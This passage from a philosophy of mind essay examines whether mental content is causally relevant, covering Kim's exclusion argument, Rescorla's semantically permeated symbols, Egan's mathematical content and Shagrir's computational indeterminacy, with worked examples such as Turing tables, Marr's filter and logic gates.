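5. Her walk does not have two independent causes in this way, and neither do actions in general.
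6. Therefore the content of her desire does not cause her legs to move.

Kim himself responded by denying premise 1 where possible. As Baumgartner explains, Kim suggested defining a mental property by its causal role and identifying each instance of it with whatever physical property plays that role. He thought this would not work for the felt qualities of experience. It doesn't work for wide content either, at least if the physical property is in the brain, because a property that the woman has and her duplicate lacks can't be identical to one that they share.

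Interventionists reject premise 4. In a tank of gas, the exact motions of the molecules are sufficient for the pressure, but temperature causes it too. The two causes are not independent, because the molecules' motions determine the temperature. List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, argue that if causes are things that make a difference to their effects, a principle like premise 4 is true in some cases and false in others. We would have to check each case, so the principle can't serve as a general premise against mental causation.

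Kim often said that if physical causes are sufficient, mental causes have no work left to do. Weslake finds the metaphor unhelpful. A cause that did some remaining work would be sufficient only in the right circumstances, which is true of most causes in science. Striking a match lights it only if there is oxygen and the match is dry, but striking it is still a cause. Similarly, the woman's desire need not be sufficient on its own to be a cause of her walk.

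Premise 4 also casts doubt on many causes that are not mental. If the particles in a gun are sufficient for the state of the victim's body, then by the same reasoning the firing of the gun is not a cause of death. Many philosophers conclude that Kim's argument proves too much, though Kim tried to show that it does not generalise in this way. Blanchard warns interventionists against relying heavily on this objection, because Woodward's original conditions lead to the same result for guns.

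Kim claimed that his argument relied on a perfectly intuitive understanding of causation. In *Experiments on Causal Exclusion*, Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo tested this claim in three experiments with non-philosophers. Participants were willing to count both a higher-level property and the physical properties that realised it as causes, and they saw no problem with effects regularly having both. This removes one of Kim's reasons for his premise, though it doesn't settle what causation is, since most people could be wrong about it.

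Kim had a better point about philosophers who defend mental causation with statements about what would have happened otherwise. In a passage that Weslake quotes, he complained that they must explain what makes such statements true, not just point out that we accept them, since an epiphenomenalist can accept them too.

The amended interventionist theory partly meets this demand, because it does not count every mental property as causally relevant. Suppose, as some dualists believe, that a desire could change without any physical change. We could then hold her whole brain fixed and change only the desire. If her brain was already sufficient for the walk, she would still walk to the same place, so the desire would be causally irrelevant to the walk. This result does not apply to a desire whose content her physical state determines, because we can't change that desire while holding everything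 physical fixed.

In *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) still regard the interventionist version of the exclusion argument as a serious threat, and propose to weaken the assumption that physical states strictly fix mental ones. I think Kim's argument adds little to the vehicle objection. A sufficient physical cause does not by itself exclude content, so premise 4 gives no reason to deny that the woman's desire for water took her to the sink. But interventionists can claim that her desire took her there only if changing it counts as a fair test, and they have not shown this for wide content.

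## Symbols identified by what they represent

Critics of Rescorla's argument say that the syntax of the woman's desire sends her to the sink. They assume that the symbol in her head has a syntax, so that one could identify it without mentioning water. Rescorla doubts that most mental symbols are like this.

### Two claims about computation

In the 3:16 interview, Rescorla rejects two claims that philosophers often conflate. The first is that computation is insensitive to content. The second is that computation operates on syntactic items, which are identified by something like their shape, with any content added later. He points out that someone could accept the second claim and still hold that computation is sensitive to content.

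The police may identify a woman by her fingerprints, but if a chair collapses under her, the cause is her weight. Similarly, a mental symbol could be the symbol it is because of its shape and still have a content that affects what happens next. Rescorla's argument about water and orange juice is compatible with this, because it requires that changing what a person wants would change the underlying representation, which could happen even if representations were pieces of syntax.

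His position would be stronger, however, if he denied that there are any syntactic items in her head. If her desire has no syntax, its syntax can't be what makes her go to the sink.

### What Turing's definition leaves open

Rescorla now thinks the definition of a Turing machine does not imply that the machine manipulates syntactic items, though philosophers often write as if it did. He once used the standard wording himself, writing in *Church's Thesis and the Conceptual Analysis of Computability* (2007) that Turing machines "manipulate syntactic entities".

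We can write a machine table as a function, δ:

δ(state, symbol) = (new symbol, direction, new state).

Turing assumed that the machine has finitely many basic symbols, which it can write in memory locations and erase. The machine must also react differently to different symbols, or it could not follow the table. But as Rescorla notes in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Turing said very little about what symbols are. The function δ works equally well whether two marks count as the same symbol because they have the same shape or because they represent the same thing.

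For example, suppose a machine turns a list of drinks into a list of places to find them. It has one working state, A.

| If the square holds | The machine |
|---|---|
| WATER | erases it, writes SINK, moves right, stays in A |
| JUICE | erases it, writes REFRIGERATOR, moves right, stays in A |
| nothing | stops |

The words in capitals are names for symbols, which may look like anything. Let us stipulate that a symbol counts as WATER only if it represents water, and likewise for the others. We can then write a second table by putting △ for WATER, □ for JUICE, ○ for SINK and ◇ for REFRIGERATOR, and stipulate that these symbols are the same whenever their shapes are the same. Both tables produce a run of three steps:

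| | Symbols sorted by content | Symbols sorted by shape |
|---|---|---|
| Start | WATER JUICE WATER | △ □ △ |
| Step 1 | SINK JUICE WATER | ○ □ △ |
| Step 2 | SINK REFRIGERATOR WATER | ○ ◇ △ |
| Step 3 | SINK REFRIGERATOR SINK | ○ ◇ ○ |

The tables differ in which machines they describe. A machine that uses a star for water can follow the content table but not the shape table. Now suppose people start using triangles for juice and squares for water. A machine that follows the shape table will still write a circle whenever it reads a triangle. The triangle is now JUICE and the circle is still SINK, so the machine no longer follows the content table.

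This machine has only derived intentionality, so the content of its symbols makes no difference to the shapes it writes. Yet we can still sort its symbols by content. So content may be causally irrelevant even if it is part of what makes a symbol the symbol it is. Similarly, a coin is a genuine American quarter only if the United States Mint made it, but a drinks machine responds to its size and metal, so it will accept a slug that matches a quarter closely enough in both.

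David Chalmers reads Turing differently, as defining his machines in terms of syntactic patterns and the ways they change. Calzavarini and Paternoster quote this view in *The Semantic View of Computation and the Argument from the Cognitive Science Practice* (2021). Turing did picture symbols as ink marks when he explained why the alphabet must be finite. With infinitely many marks, he thought, some would be too alike to tell apart. His argument requires that the machine can distinguish its symbols, and ink marks are only one way to meet that condition. Rescorla therefore seems to be right that the definition is neutral. That removes one argument for formal syntax, though it gives no reason to think that mental symbols have content by nature.

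The definition also doesn't specify which numbers a machine's symbols stand for, as with the row of strokes that people could read in binary. Rescorla argued in 2007 that this is a problem for anyone who thinks Turing explained what makes a function on numbers computable. Suppose a machine leaves its tape unchanged. We could read a row of *n* strokes as the number *n* at the start, and at the end as 1 if the *n*th computer program eventually stops and 0 if it doesn't. On that reading, the idle machine computes a function that no Turing machine can compute. To rule this out, we have to require a computable way of matching strokes with numbers, but computability is what we were trying to explain.

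### Semantically permeated symbols

Rescorla sets out his alternative in *From Ockham to Turing – and Back Again* (2017). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, William of Ockham gave the first systematic account of a mental language in his *Summa Logicae* of about 1323. Fodor revived the idea and combined it with Turing's model of computation, but he treated mental words as pieces of syntax that could have meant something else. Rescorla keeps mental words and Turing-style computation but rejects Fodor's view that the words are pieces of syntax.

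Rescorla calls a symbol "semantically permeated" if what it represents is part of what makes it the symbol it is. On this view, the mental word WATER could not have stood for juice, because any symbol that stood for juice would have been a different word. The English word "gift" means a present and the German word "Gift" means poison. They count as one word if we sort words by spelling and as two if we sort by meaning. Fodor sorts mental words by something like their spelling, while Rescorla sorts them partly by what they mean.

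In the abstract for his talk *Reifying Representations* (UC Irvine, 2018), Rescorla treats a mental representation as an abstract type that marks the exercise of a capacity to represent something. To say that WATER occurs in the woman's desire is to classify her state as one in which she uses her ability to represent water. On this view, a symbol can have its content by nature even though the pattern of neural activity could have represented something else. If the pattern had done so, it would not have been an occurrence of WATER, just as a widow would not have been a widow if she had never married.

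This makes the view less mysterious, but it also makes such classifications easy to produce. We can classify states in many ways, so the question is why we should classify mental states by what they represent. Rescorla accepts this question. In a passage that Calzavarini and Paternoster quote, he says that the central issue is "not ontological but explanatory". On his view, we should sort mental symbols the way our best psychological explanations do.

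Susan Schneider objected that sorting symbols by content gives the wrong results when people think of one thing in two ways. A man may believe that the evening star is a planet and deny that the morning star is, without realising that both are Venus. If a symbol's identity depended only on the object it represents, he would have one symbol for Venus, and we could not explain why he accepts one sentence and rejects the other. Rescorla replies that Schneider has considered only one way of sorting by content. He prefers to follow Frege and include the way a thinker represents the object, so that the man has two symbols for Venus. A critic may suspect that these "ways of representing" are just syntax under another name, so Rescorla needs to say how they differ from syntax without relying on the fact that the man has two symbols. He thinks he can do this with an account on which ways of representing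 depend partly on the thinker's surroundings.

Rescorla says he has not defined semantic permeation precisely enough to settle whether some borderline cases qualify. For example, a mental word like THAT might always pick out whatever the thinker is attending to, and so represent a cup on one occasion and a dog on another. That general role would be part of the word's nature, but representing the cup in particular would not.

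Rescorla also does not think that all mental computation uses semantically permeated symbols. Some invertebrates navigate by dead reckoning, tracking their position by adding up the distances and directions they have travelled. He suggests that scientists describe some of these cases without mentioning representation, and that formal syntax may suit those cases better.

### The evidence from perception

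Christopher Peacocke introduced the term "content-involving" for computational descriptions that identify a system's states by what they represent. He and Tyler Burge both drew on the psychology of perception.

When we see an object, the angle it takes up in our visual field does not settle how big it is, because a small thing nearby can take up the same angle as a large thing far away. Psychologists describe the visual system as estimating the object's size from this angle and an estimate of its distance. The width is

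*w* = 2*d* tan(θ/2),

where *d* is the distance and θ the angle. If the angle is 2 degrees, an estimated distance of 5 metres gives a width of about 17 centimetres, and 10 metres gives about 35. In this explanation, psychologists pick out one inner state as an estimate of distance and another as an estimate of width. Both are about the object in front of the perceiver, and either can be wrong.

Burge said that textbooks of perceptual psychology contain no purely syntactic structures. Rescorla makes a similar point about Bayesian models. The expectation that things move slowly, for instance, is a set of probabilities for the speeds of objects. Hartry Field proposed attaching the probabilities to pieces of syntax instead. Rescorla answers that we can't assume a science would still explain things successfully after such a large change in how it identifies its subject matter.

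Peacocke had a more general argument. He thought that non-semantic facts about what is inside the perceiver could not alone explain how the visual system comes to represent an object as being a certain distance away, since representing a distance involves relations to things outside.

Gualtiero Piccinini objects that an explanation need not describe causes in the same terms as their effects. We can explain why bread is soft without supposing that yeast is soft. Peacocke could rightly reply that the explanation must include the relations to distance somewhere. But a psychologist could describe the processing in terms of syntax, then add a separate account of how the inner states relate to distances in the world. Peacocke allows that both kinds of description may be correct at different levels. Burge is more sceptical that syntax adds anything to the study of perception.

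The way psychologists describe perception is good evidence that content is useful in explaining it, but weaker evidence that content is causally relevant.

### Chalmers on what it takes to carry out a computation

If some mental computations operate on semantically permeated symbols, only a system with content can carry them out. This conflicts with Chalmers's account of what it takes for a physical system to implement an abstract computation.

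On Chalmers's account, roughly, a system implements a computation if we can match its physical states with the computation's formal states in such a way that the physical changes mirror the formal ones. Let *f* be the matching. If the system is in physical state *p* and receives input *i*, it must go into some state *p*′ for which

*f*(*p*′) = δ(*f*(*p*), *i*).

The match has to hold for the inputs the system might have received as well as those it did, so a rock that happened to pass through a suitable series of states would not qualify. The parts can be made of anything, as long as they have the right pattern of cause and effect among them, which Chalmers calls the system's causal topology. Research on neural networks uses a related kind of matching called causal abstraction.

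Rescorla's *Against Structuralist Theories of Computational Implementation* (2013) calls this kind of view "structuralism" and opposes it with examples from computer science. He argues that implementing a computation sometimes requires the right content as well as the right causal organisation. For example, his two identical machines in societies that count in base 10 and base 13 have the same causal topology, but he holds that only the base 10 machine carries out Euclid's algorithm.

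Rescorla offers a rival account, on which a system implements a computational model if and only if the model accurately describes it. The account applies even where no content is involved. One state of his simple lift is being on the first floor with the door open, so a system can implement the lift's table only if it has a door and can move between floors. If we connected four lamps to four buttons so that the lamps went on and off in the same pattern, they would implement the table on Chalmers's definition but not on Rescorla's.

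A structuralist can reply that the lamps and the lift carry out the same computation, although only the lift can take you upstairs. It seems natural for an engineer to say this when testing a lift's controller on a bench, with lamps in place of the motor and door. But Rescorla's account also fits something engineers say. If a program is supposed to find the greatest common divisor of 187 and 26 and gives 5, they will say it has a bug, and they can't say so without taking its numerals to represent numbers.

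*The False Dichotomy Between Causal Realization and Semantic Computation*, which defends a mechanistic account of computation, holds that semantic and causal accounts are compatible. All computations might require a system to have the right causal organisation, and some might also require it to have the right content.

Chalmers values structural descriptions partly for their generality, since a brain and a silicon chip could share a causal topology. Rescorla replies that a more general description is not always a better explanation. The Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model predator and prey populations, also fit some chemical and economic systems. But if we want to know why there are fewer hares this year, we need to know the number of foxes, and it doesn't help to learn that the same equations describe a chemical reaction.

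Even if Rescorla is right about what "implementation" means, an epiphenomenalist can restate the worry without using the word. Suppose the causal topology of the woman's brain is enough to determine that she walks to the sink. The epiphenomenalist can then ask what difference the content of her desire makes, even if a system needs that content to carry out the same computation.

### Fodor's demand for a local mechanism

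Fodor asked a similar question. If her desire is about water partly because of her past dealings with water, its content depends partly on events that happened years ago and miles away. Those events can affect her legs now only through traces they have left inside her. So we need a description of what is inside her that leaves out her history and surroundings, and Fodor thought formal syntax would provide it.

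Rescorla can agree that there must be a local mechanism and say that neuroscientists describe it. The dispute is about whether we also need an intermediate level of formal syntax that leaves out content but is abstract enough for brains and chips to share. Fodor's argument does not show that we need this level.

Rescorla accepts that a syntactic level of description is useful in computer engineering. Someone designing a calculator wants a blueprint that does not depend on the exact hardware, and does not need to specify how the numerals come to stand for numbers. But psychologists are trying to explain a system that already exists, so he thinks they have no similar reason to describe it syntactically.

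A harder case for Rescorla is a man on Twin Earth who is not the woman's duplicate and whose brain uses quite different patterns of activity. He wants XYZ, believes there is some at the sink, and walks there. He and the woman share neither a neural pattern nor a wide content. If their walks have the same explanation, it must cite something else that they share, such as syntax or narrow content. Rescorla could deny that the explanation is the same, and say that her walk is due to a desire for water and his to a desire for XYZ. This is consistent with what he says about generality, but it means giving up an explanation that the two walks seem to share.

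Calzavarini and Paternoster argue that cognitive scientists do use formal syntactic descriptions, and that these help to explain things. One of their examples is divisive normalisation, in which the response of a neuron depends on its own input divided by a factor that includes the activity of many others. A simple version is

*R* = *D* / (*c* + *T*),

where *D* is the input to the neuron, *T* the total input to the group and *c* a constant. As an invented example, let *D* be 20, *T* 30 and *c* 10, so that *R* is 0.5. If a stronger stimulus doubles all the inputs, *R* rises only to about 0.57.

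Neuroscientists developed this model to explain responses in the primary visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes, and have since applied it to smell, hearing and other functions. The equation is the same whether the inputs come from lights or odours, and different neural circuits may carry it out. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that the model explains why neurons respond this way, because dividing by the group's activity lets them transmit more information. Calzavarini and Paternoster add that such a model is fruitful, since finding normalisation in one part of the brain gives researchers a reason to look for it elsewhere. They conclude that cognitive scientists identify computations partly by content and partly by syntax.

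Their examples count against the view that formal syntactic descriptions have little place in cognitive science. But they use "formal syntactic" broadly, for any description that leaves out both content and hardware details, and they concede that some people would not call this syntax. Nothing in the equation resembles the words and sentences of Fodor's mental language. So normalisation's success in explaining how neurons respond to light is little reason to think that a desire for water has a syntax.

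An epiphenomenalist would not need a mental language, though. An abstract description would be enough if it applied to the woman and to others who act as she does, and predicted their walks without mentioning what they want. Nobody has yet produced such a description for desires. Until someone does, the epiphenomenalist can still point to the neurons that carry her desire, and Rescorla must still explain why changing those neurons can be a fair test of the desire's content.

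## Two rival accounts of what content does

Rescorla takes psychologists' descriptions at face value when they describe an inner state by what it represents. Frances Egan, by contrast, thinks that a computational theory explains what a system does by specifying the mathematical function it computes, and that theorists add talk of edges or distances as commentary. Oron Shagrir agrees that computational theories are mathematical, but argues that content helps determine which function a system computes.

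### Mathematics and its gloss

On Egan's account, a physical system adds if we can match its states with numbers so that entering the state matched with *n* and then the state matched with *m* causes it to enter the state matched with *n* + *m*. She calls these numbers the mathematical content of the states.

One of her examples is a filter in David Marr's theory of vision (1982). It takes in the intensity of light at each point of the image on the retina and helps to find where the intensity changes sharply. Marr's exact description of the operation is

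∇²*G* ∗ *I*,

where *I* is the image, *G* is a bell-shaped function that blurs it slightly, and ∇² measures how quickly the rate of change is itself changing. The star means that the filter does this at every point. As a simplified illustration without the blurring, take six points in a row with intensities 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 20. For each of the four inner points, add the intensities of its two neighbours and subtract twice its own. The results are 0, 10, −10 and 0. The sign changes between the third and fourth points, just where the image gets brighter.

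Her other example is Shadmehr and Wise's (2005) theory of reaching. In this theory, the brain works out where the hand is, subtracts that position from the target's, and converts the difference into changes in joint angles. If the hand is at (20, 10) and the target is at (50, 30), the difference is (30, 20). Egan points out that a sailor could do the same subtraction to set a course for buried treasure, given the positions of the ship and the treasure relative to the home port.

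The mathematical descriptions do not depend on what the mechanisms are for. Marr's filter would compute the same function in an auditory system. A vision scientist therefore also has to explain how computing this function helps an animal see. On Earth, sharp changes in intensity that show up at several degrees of blurring usually come from something physically significant, such as the boundary of an object. Egan counts general facts like this as part of the "theory proper", along with the function, the algorithm and the vehicles. She assigns the statement that some of the vehicles represent edges to an "intentional gloss", and calls this everyday kind of content "cognitive content".

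The gloss allows for misrepresentation. In dim light, a shadow may put the visual system into a state it normally enters in response to an edge, even though the system has computed its usual function correctly. We say the system misrepresented the shadow as an edge because the animal failed to see what was there, and seeing what is there is the ability we wanted to explain.

Noam Chomsky goes further than Egan and holds that the "representations" in theories of vision and language do not represent anything, and that content appears only when scientists present their theories informally. Egan agrees that content belongs in the informal presentation but thinks Chomsky underestimates its role there. Scientists began by asking how people see and grasp objects, and a theory that mentioned only filters and vectors would not make clear that those questions had been answered. Egan (2014) adds in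 *Reply to Matthen* that cognitive content helps us track the flow of information through a system.

Egan's account is about explanation, and she does not use interventions to test whether content is causally relevant. But if she is right, Rescorla's argument loses some of its support. He argues that we should sort mental symbols the way our best psychological explanations do, and on Egan's view those explanations sort them by mathematics.

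### One mechanism on two planets

Egan supports her view with an imaginary mechanism called Visua. It computes the depth of nearby surfaces from disparity, the small differences between the images in the two eyes. Its states vary with changes in depth, so the scientist describing it says that it represents edges. Twin Visua is a physical duplicate on another planet, where light behaves differently. There the same states vary with shadows instead of edges, and tracking shadows helps the creatures there see what is around them.

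Visua and Twin Visua compute the same functions using the same algorithms and neural hardware. Yet the same neural process represents a change in depth on Earth and a change in illumination on Twin Earth. Egan concludes that what the process represents does not help determine which computational process it is.

Her case is more troubling for Rescorla than Putnam's, because an edge is not much like a shadow, whereas Putnam's woman and her duplicate both want something like water. If surroundings alone can change whether a state represents an edge or a shadow, inner workings may determine less of its content than Rescorla needs. He could answer that Visua is only a small part of a visual system, and that a desire's many links to other states leave much less room for reinterpretation.

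Egan continues the example by supposing that the scientist who described Visua has written a popular book on it, and that an editor wants a new edition that will sell on both planets. Neither "edge" nor "shadow" works on both, so the scientist coins "edgedow" for a property that covers the two. Readers on each planet then need their own appendix explaining how edgedows relate to what they see, and sales on Earth fall sharply. The editor learns that a description in terms of content has to suit the audience. Even "edgedow" would not suit every audience, since on a third planet the same mechanism might track something else.

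The story shows that theorists can choose between descriptions, but people often choose between descriptions that are both true. A doctor may tell a patient to cut down on salt and a colleague to restrict the patient's sodium, and both words refer to something that affects blood pressure. Egan includes in the theory proper the fact that Visua's states vary with edges on Earth. Someone who thinks that representing edges consists in varying with them, and guiding sight because of it, can say that Egan has included content in the theory under another name.

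Egan answers that there are too many such relations. A frog shoots out its tongue at small dark moving things, which are usually flies. The state in its visual system that triggers the tongue varies with flies, with food, and with small dark moving things. She thinks that no natural relation makes one of these *the* content, and that theorists pick the one that suits what they are explaining. Whether content belongs in the theory therefore depends on whether something about the system, and not just the theorist's purposes, narrows the choice.

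### The choice of units

Egan thinks the states in a computational theory have their mathematical content essentially, so a state with different mathematical content would be a different computational state. One objection is that the numbers depend on our units of measurement.

Suppose Visua's eyes are a distance *a* apart and look at a surface a distance *D* away. If two points on the surface differ slightly in depth, the difference is roughly

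Δ*d* = *δD*²/*a*,

where *δ* is the disparity as an angle in radians. Let *a* be 6.5 centimetres, *D* 100 centimetres and *δ* 0.00065. The difference in depth is then 0.00065 × 10,000 / 6.5, which is 1 centimetre. If we measure in metres, the same calculation gives 0.01. In centimetres the mechanism multiplies the disparity by about 1,538, and in metres by about 15.4. These are different mathematical functions, and nothing in Visua favours centimetres.

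Egan treats edges as part of the gloss because the choice of the word reflects our interests. A critic can object that the choice of centimetres reflects our interests too, and that the difference in depth, which stays the same when we change units, is cognitive content.

Egan could reply that a mechanism belongs with a family of functions that differ only in scale. This reply works well for reaching. A difference of (30, 20) in centimetres is (0.3, 0.2) in metres, and the brain finds it by subtraction either way. The reply works less well when two scales differ by more than a constant factor. A slide rule adds lengths, and because its numbers are spaced logarithmically, it also multiplies numbers. To find 2 × 3, someone puts a length of about 0.30 next to a length of about 0.48 and reads off the number at 0.78, which is 6. Whether we say the slide rule adds or multiplies depends on how we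 match its states with numbers.

Egan concedes that theorists have practical reasons for assigning even mathematical content, since they choose functions from a "toolbox" that mathematicians already understand well. Her claim that mathematical content is essential and cognitive content is a gloss needs a sharper contrast between the two than this concession allows.

The objection does not restore edges to the theory. The critic is right that a difference in depth stays the same when we change units, but Egan's example compares mechanisms on different planets. Both mechanisms have the same family of functions, but Twin Visua's states do not vary with depth in that way.

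### Cells that respond to faces

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends content on Egan's terms. According to Heemskerk, Egan allows content into the theory proper only if it meets two conditions: scientists must identify the states they study partly by content, and a natural relation, not the scientists' convenience, must fix that content. Heemskerk accepts both conditions and argues that Chang and Tsao's (2017) study of face recognition in macaques meets them.

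Chang and Tsao marked landmarks by hand on photographs of 200 faces. They used a statistical method to find the 25 features of shape that varied most among the faces, such as the height of the hairline together with the width of the face. They did the same for appearance, which covers things like the texture and colour of the skin. Each face then became a list of 50 numbers. They found that the response of a face cell depends on a dot product,

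*r* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₅₀*x*₅₀,

where the *x*'s describe the face and the *w*'s show how strongly the cell responds to each feature. In one set of brain areas most of these cells responded mainly to shape, and in another area mainly to appearance.

Both kinds of cell compute a dot product, so in Heemskerk's view the function they compute does not distinguish them. Chang and Tsao distinguish them by what the cells represent.

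Egan can reply that two cells may both compute dot products and still compute different functions, just as doubling and tripling are different functions although both are multiplication. Suppose there were only two features, shape *x*₁ and appearance *x*₂. A cell with weights (2, 0) computes 2*x*₁, and a cell with weights (0, 2) computes 2*x*₂. For a face with values (3, 5), the first gives 6 and the second 10.

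Heemskerk anticipates this reply and answers that no mathematical principle determines the weights. The weights reflect which aspects of a face the cell responds to, and if we leave those aspects out, we have not explained how the monkey recognises faces. This is true, but Egan's theory proper already includes facts about what inner states vary with. The study shows that scientists have to say what the numbers measure, but it is less clear that they also have to say the cells represent what is measured.

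Heemskerk's account helps more with the second condition. Researchers can often decode more from a neuron's activity than the rest of the brain can. In a simplified version of one of Heemskerk's examples, a neuron fires 50 times a second when an animal sees green and 100 times when it sees blue. A researcher can read the colour from the neuron. But if the neurons further along respond to any rate above 50 as they would to 50, the animal cannot use the difference. Heemskerk proposes that a state represents only what earlier parts of the system can detect and later parts can decode, so the limits on what it represents come from the system rather than from a textbook's readers.

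They also fit the interventionist account of causal relevance. If later neurons cannot respond to a difference, introducing that difference will not change what they do. Heemskerk's restriction therefore rules out contents that could not affect behaviour, though the contents it allows do not necessarily affect behaviour.

To show that they do, Heemskerk imagines that every face becomes as flat as a mannequin's but gives off its own sound, and that the cells that used to carry information about shape now carry it about sound. The monkey then either stops recognising faces or recognises them by a different method of coding. Either way, the system changes along with the content. But the example requires the receptors feeding the cells to become sensitive to sound. A critic can say that the new connections made the difference, just as critics of Rescorla say that a new vehicle causes the woman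 to go to the refrigerator. In Egan's example of Visua and Twin Visua, by contrast, the content changes without any internal change.

Heemskerk could deny that Visua and Twin Visua differ in content, since the two systems can detect and decode the same patterns. The content that passes the test in the macaque study is a particular arrangement of landmarks, which is much more specific than our everyday descriptions. Heemskerk agrees with Egan that calling the cells representations of *faces* is a gloss. The evidence about decoding is incomplete. Chang and Tsao reconstructed faces accurately from the activity of about 200 cells, which shows what researchers can decode. They hypothesise that the monkey's brain decodes the same information, but Heemskerk says that this needs further testing.

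The second condition may be too strict in any case. Egan doubts that any natural relation connects neural states to numbers, and she says computational theories do not need one. If a theory can include mathematical content without such a relation, she needs a further reason to require one for cognitive content.

### A gate that computes two functions

Shagrir's view starts from a fact about simple electronic parts. In *The indeterminacy of computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) describe a gate with two inputs and one output. The voltage at each is always either between 0.2 and 0.7 volts or between 1.0 and 1.5 volts, and the output is in the higher range only if both inputs are. To treat the gate as computing a logical function, we have to decide which range stands for "true" (T) and which for "false" (F).

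| Input 1 (volts) | Input 2 (volts) | Output (volts) | If the higher range is T | If the lower range is T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.7 | 0.2–0.7 | 0.2–0.7 | F, F → F | T, T → T |
| 0.2–0.7 | 1.0–1.5 | 0.2–0.7 | F, T → F | T, F → T |
| 1.0–1.5 | 0.2–0.7 | 0.2–0.7 | T, F → F | F, T → T |
| 1.0–1.5 | 1.0–1.5 | 1.0–1.5 | T, T → T | F, F → F |

In the fourth column, the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the gate computes "and". In the fifth, the output is true when at least one input is true, so it computes "or". The voltages are the same in both columns, and nothing about the gate makes either labelling the right one. This is an example of computational indeterminacy.

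Some devices compute the same function under both labellings. A gate that turns high voltage into low and low into high computes "not" either way, and Fresco and colleagues add that a circuit built only from such gates also computes the same function either way. But many devices compute two functions, and Fresco and colleagues think brains may take advantage of this by using one group of neurons for several tasks.

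A second kind of indeterminacy concerns how we group the voltages. Shagrir, in *Content, Computation and Externalism*, describes a gate whose voltages can be low (under 2.5 volts), middling (2.5 to 5) or high (over 5). Two low inputs give a low output, two high inputs give a high output, and any other pair gives a middling one. We can write 1 for high voltages only, or for both middling and high ones.

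| Inputs, in either order | Output | If 1 means over 5 volts | If 1 means over 2.5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middling | middling | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middling, middling | middling | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middling | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middling, high | middling | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

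The gate computes "and" if we draw the line between 0 and 1 at 5 volts, and "or" if we draw it at 2.5. This time a higher voltage counts as 1 in both readings, but they differ over which voltages count as the same symbol.

### How content might choose between them

Shagrir argues that brains probably carry out several computations at once in this way, because we can divide up the activity of their many parts in different ways. But cognitive scientists describe a system only by the computation that underlies the task they are studying. Suppose that Mary and Paul work out depth from disparity by the same computation, but one of Mary's neurons has a third level of activity, so her visual system also carries out a second computation. A vision scientist will still say that the two visual systems compute the same thing. If every computation counted, small physical differences between people would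 make it impossible to generalise about how people see.

Shagrir concludes, mainly by eliminating other candidates, that content helps to determine which computation counts. The system's internal structure does not determine this, because the system implements all of the computations. Suppose a neuron's signal is between 0 and 5 millivolts when an animal detects something green, and between 5 and 10 when it detects something red. We should then draw the line at 5 millivolts, not 2.5, because the content changes there.

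Only very abstract features of content matter here. If the lower signals represented round things and the higher ones rectangular things, we would still draw the line at 5 millivolts, and the neuron would take part in the same computation. Shagrir disagrees with Burge, who holds that specific contents such as *being green* are part of a computational description. On Shagrir's view, the computation would change only if the represented things were grouped differently. In *The Nature of Physical Computation*, Shagrir (2022) adds that a computing system has to preserve certain relations among the things it represents. He thinks stomachs and hurricanes do not compute, because their states do not represent anything.

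An argument by elimination can fail by overlooking a candidate. One alternative is to identify a computation by its actual voltages, as Joe Dewhurst proposes. Fresco and colleagues object that two "and" gates would then compute different functions if one were electrical and the other ran on water pressure, or if one worked between 0 and 10 volts and the other between 50 and 100. Another alternative is to appeal to biological function. Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2025) argue in *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* that what a system is for, including its role in the wider environment, can settle which computation it performs without bringing in content.

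Some indeterminacy may also be harmless in practice. Several theories in physics can fit the same observations, and physicists still find good reasons to prefer one. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir argue in *Computational indeterminacy and explanations in cognitive science* that cognitive scientists can choose between computational descriptions in much the same way. Fresco and colleagues recommend looking at neighbouring neurons, whose properties might rule out one of the functions. Scientists could learn from this which description to use, but not whether content is part of what makes it correct.

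### Causal relevance without sensitivity

Harbecke and Shagrir (2026) use computational indeterminacy to defend the causal relevance of content. They grant the premise that computation is insensitive to content but deny that mental content is therefore causally irrelevant. With some help from Shagrir's earlier work, we can reconstruct their reasoning like this:

1. Computations in the brain bring about behaviour, and these computations are insensitive to content.
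2. A single physical state can realise several formalisms, or abstract computational structures, at once.
3. So the physical states of a brain do not settle by themselves which computation explains a given piece of behaviour.
4. What those states represent helps to settle it.
5. Therefore content can be causally relevant to behaviour by helping to determine which computation brings it about, even if no step of that computation responds to content.

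Harbecke and Shagrir stay neutral on exactly how causes at this higher level relate to physical ones.

Rescorla rejects the premise that Harbecke and Shagrir grant, because he thinks content can affect the later steps of a mental computation. They hold that content does not have to influence any step, as long as it helps determine which computation the steps make up. Someone who thinks computation is purely formal can therefore accept their argument but not Rescorla's.

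The weak point is the move from step 4 to step 5. Rescorla agrees that content can help to determine which computation a system performs, as it does for his base 10 and base 13 machines. But both machines write the same numerals, so this does not show that content makes a causal difference to what they write. The voltage gate raises the same difficulty. Suppose its output lights a lamp when the voltage is high. If people change the labelling and leave the wiring alone, then

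lamp(do(higher range = true), *b*) = lamp(do(lower range = true), *b*)

for every pair of inputs. The gate computes "and" on one labelling and "or" on the other, and the lamp lights on exactly the same occasions.

Harbecke and Shagrir could say that brains are different because nobody can relabel their states at will. To change what a neuron's signal represents, we might have to connect it to different senses or muscles, which could well change behaviour. But a critic will reply that the new connections, rather than the new content, changed the behaviour. Harbecke and Shagrir would need to show that changing the connections is a fair way to change content, just as Rescorla has to show that changing the vehicle is.

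Their argument is more effective against people who think that the syntax of the woman's desire causes her to walk to the sink. If a pattern of neural activity has several syntactic structures at once, there may be no single syntax of her desire until something picks one out. If content picks it out, the epiphenomenalist cannot say that syntax causes the walk and content plays no part. The epiphenomenalist could say instead that the neurons cause it, but then syntax would seem to be as causally irrelevant as content.

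### The exchange between Shagrir and Egan

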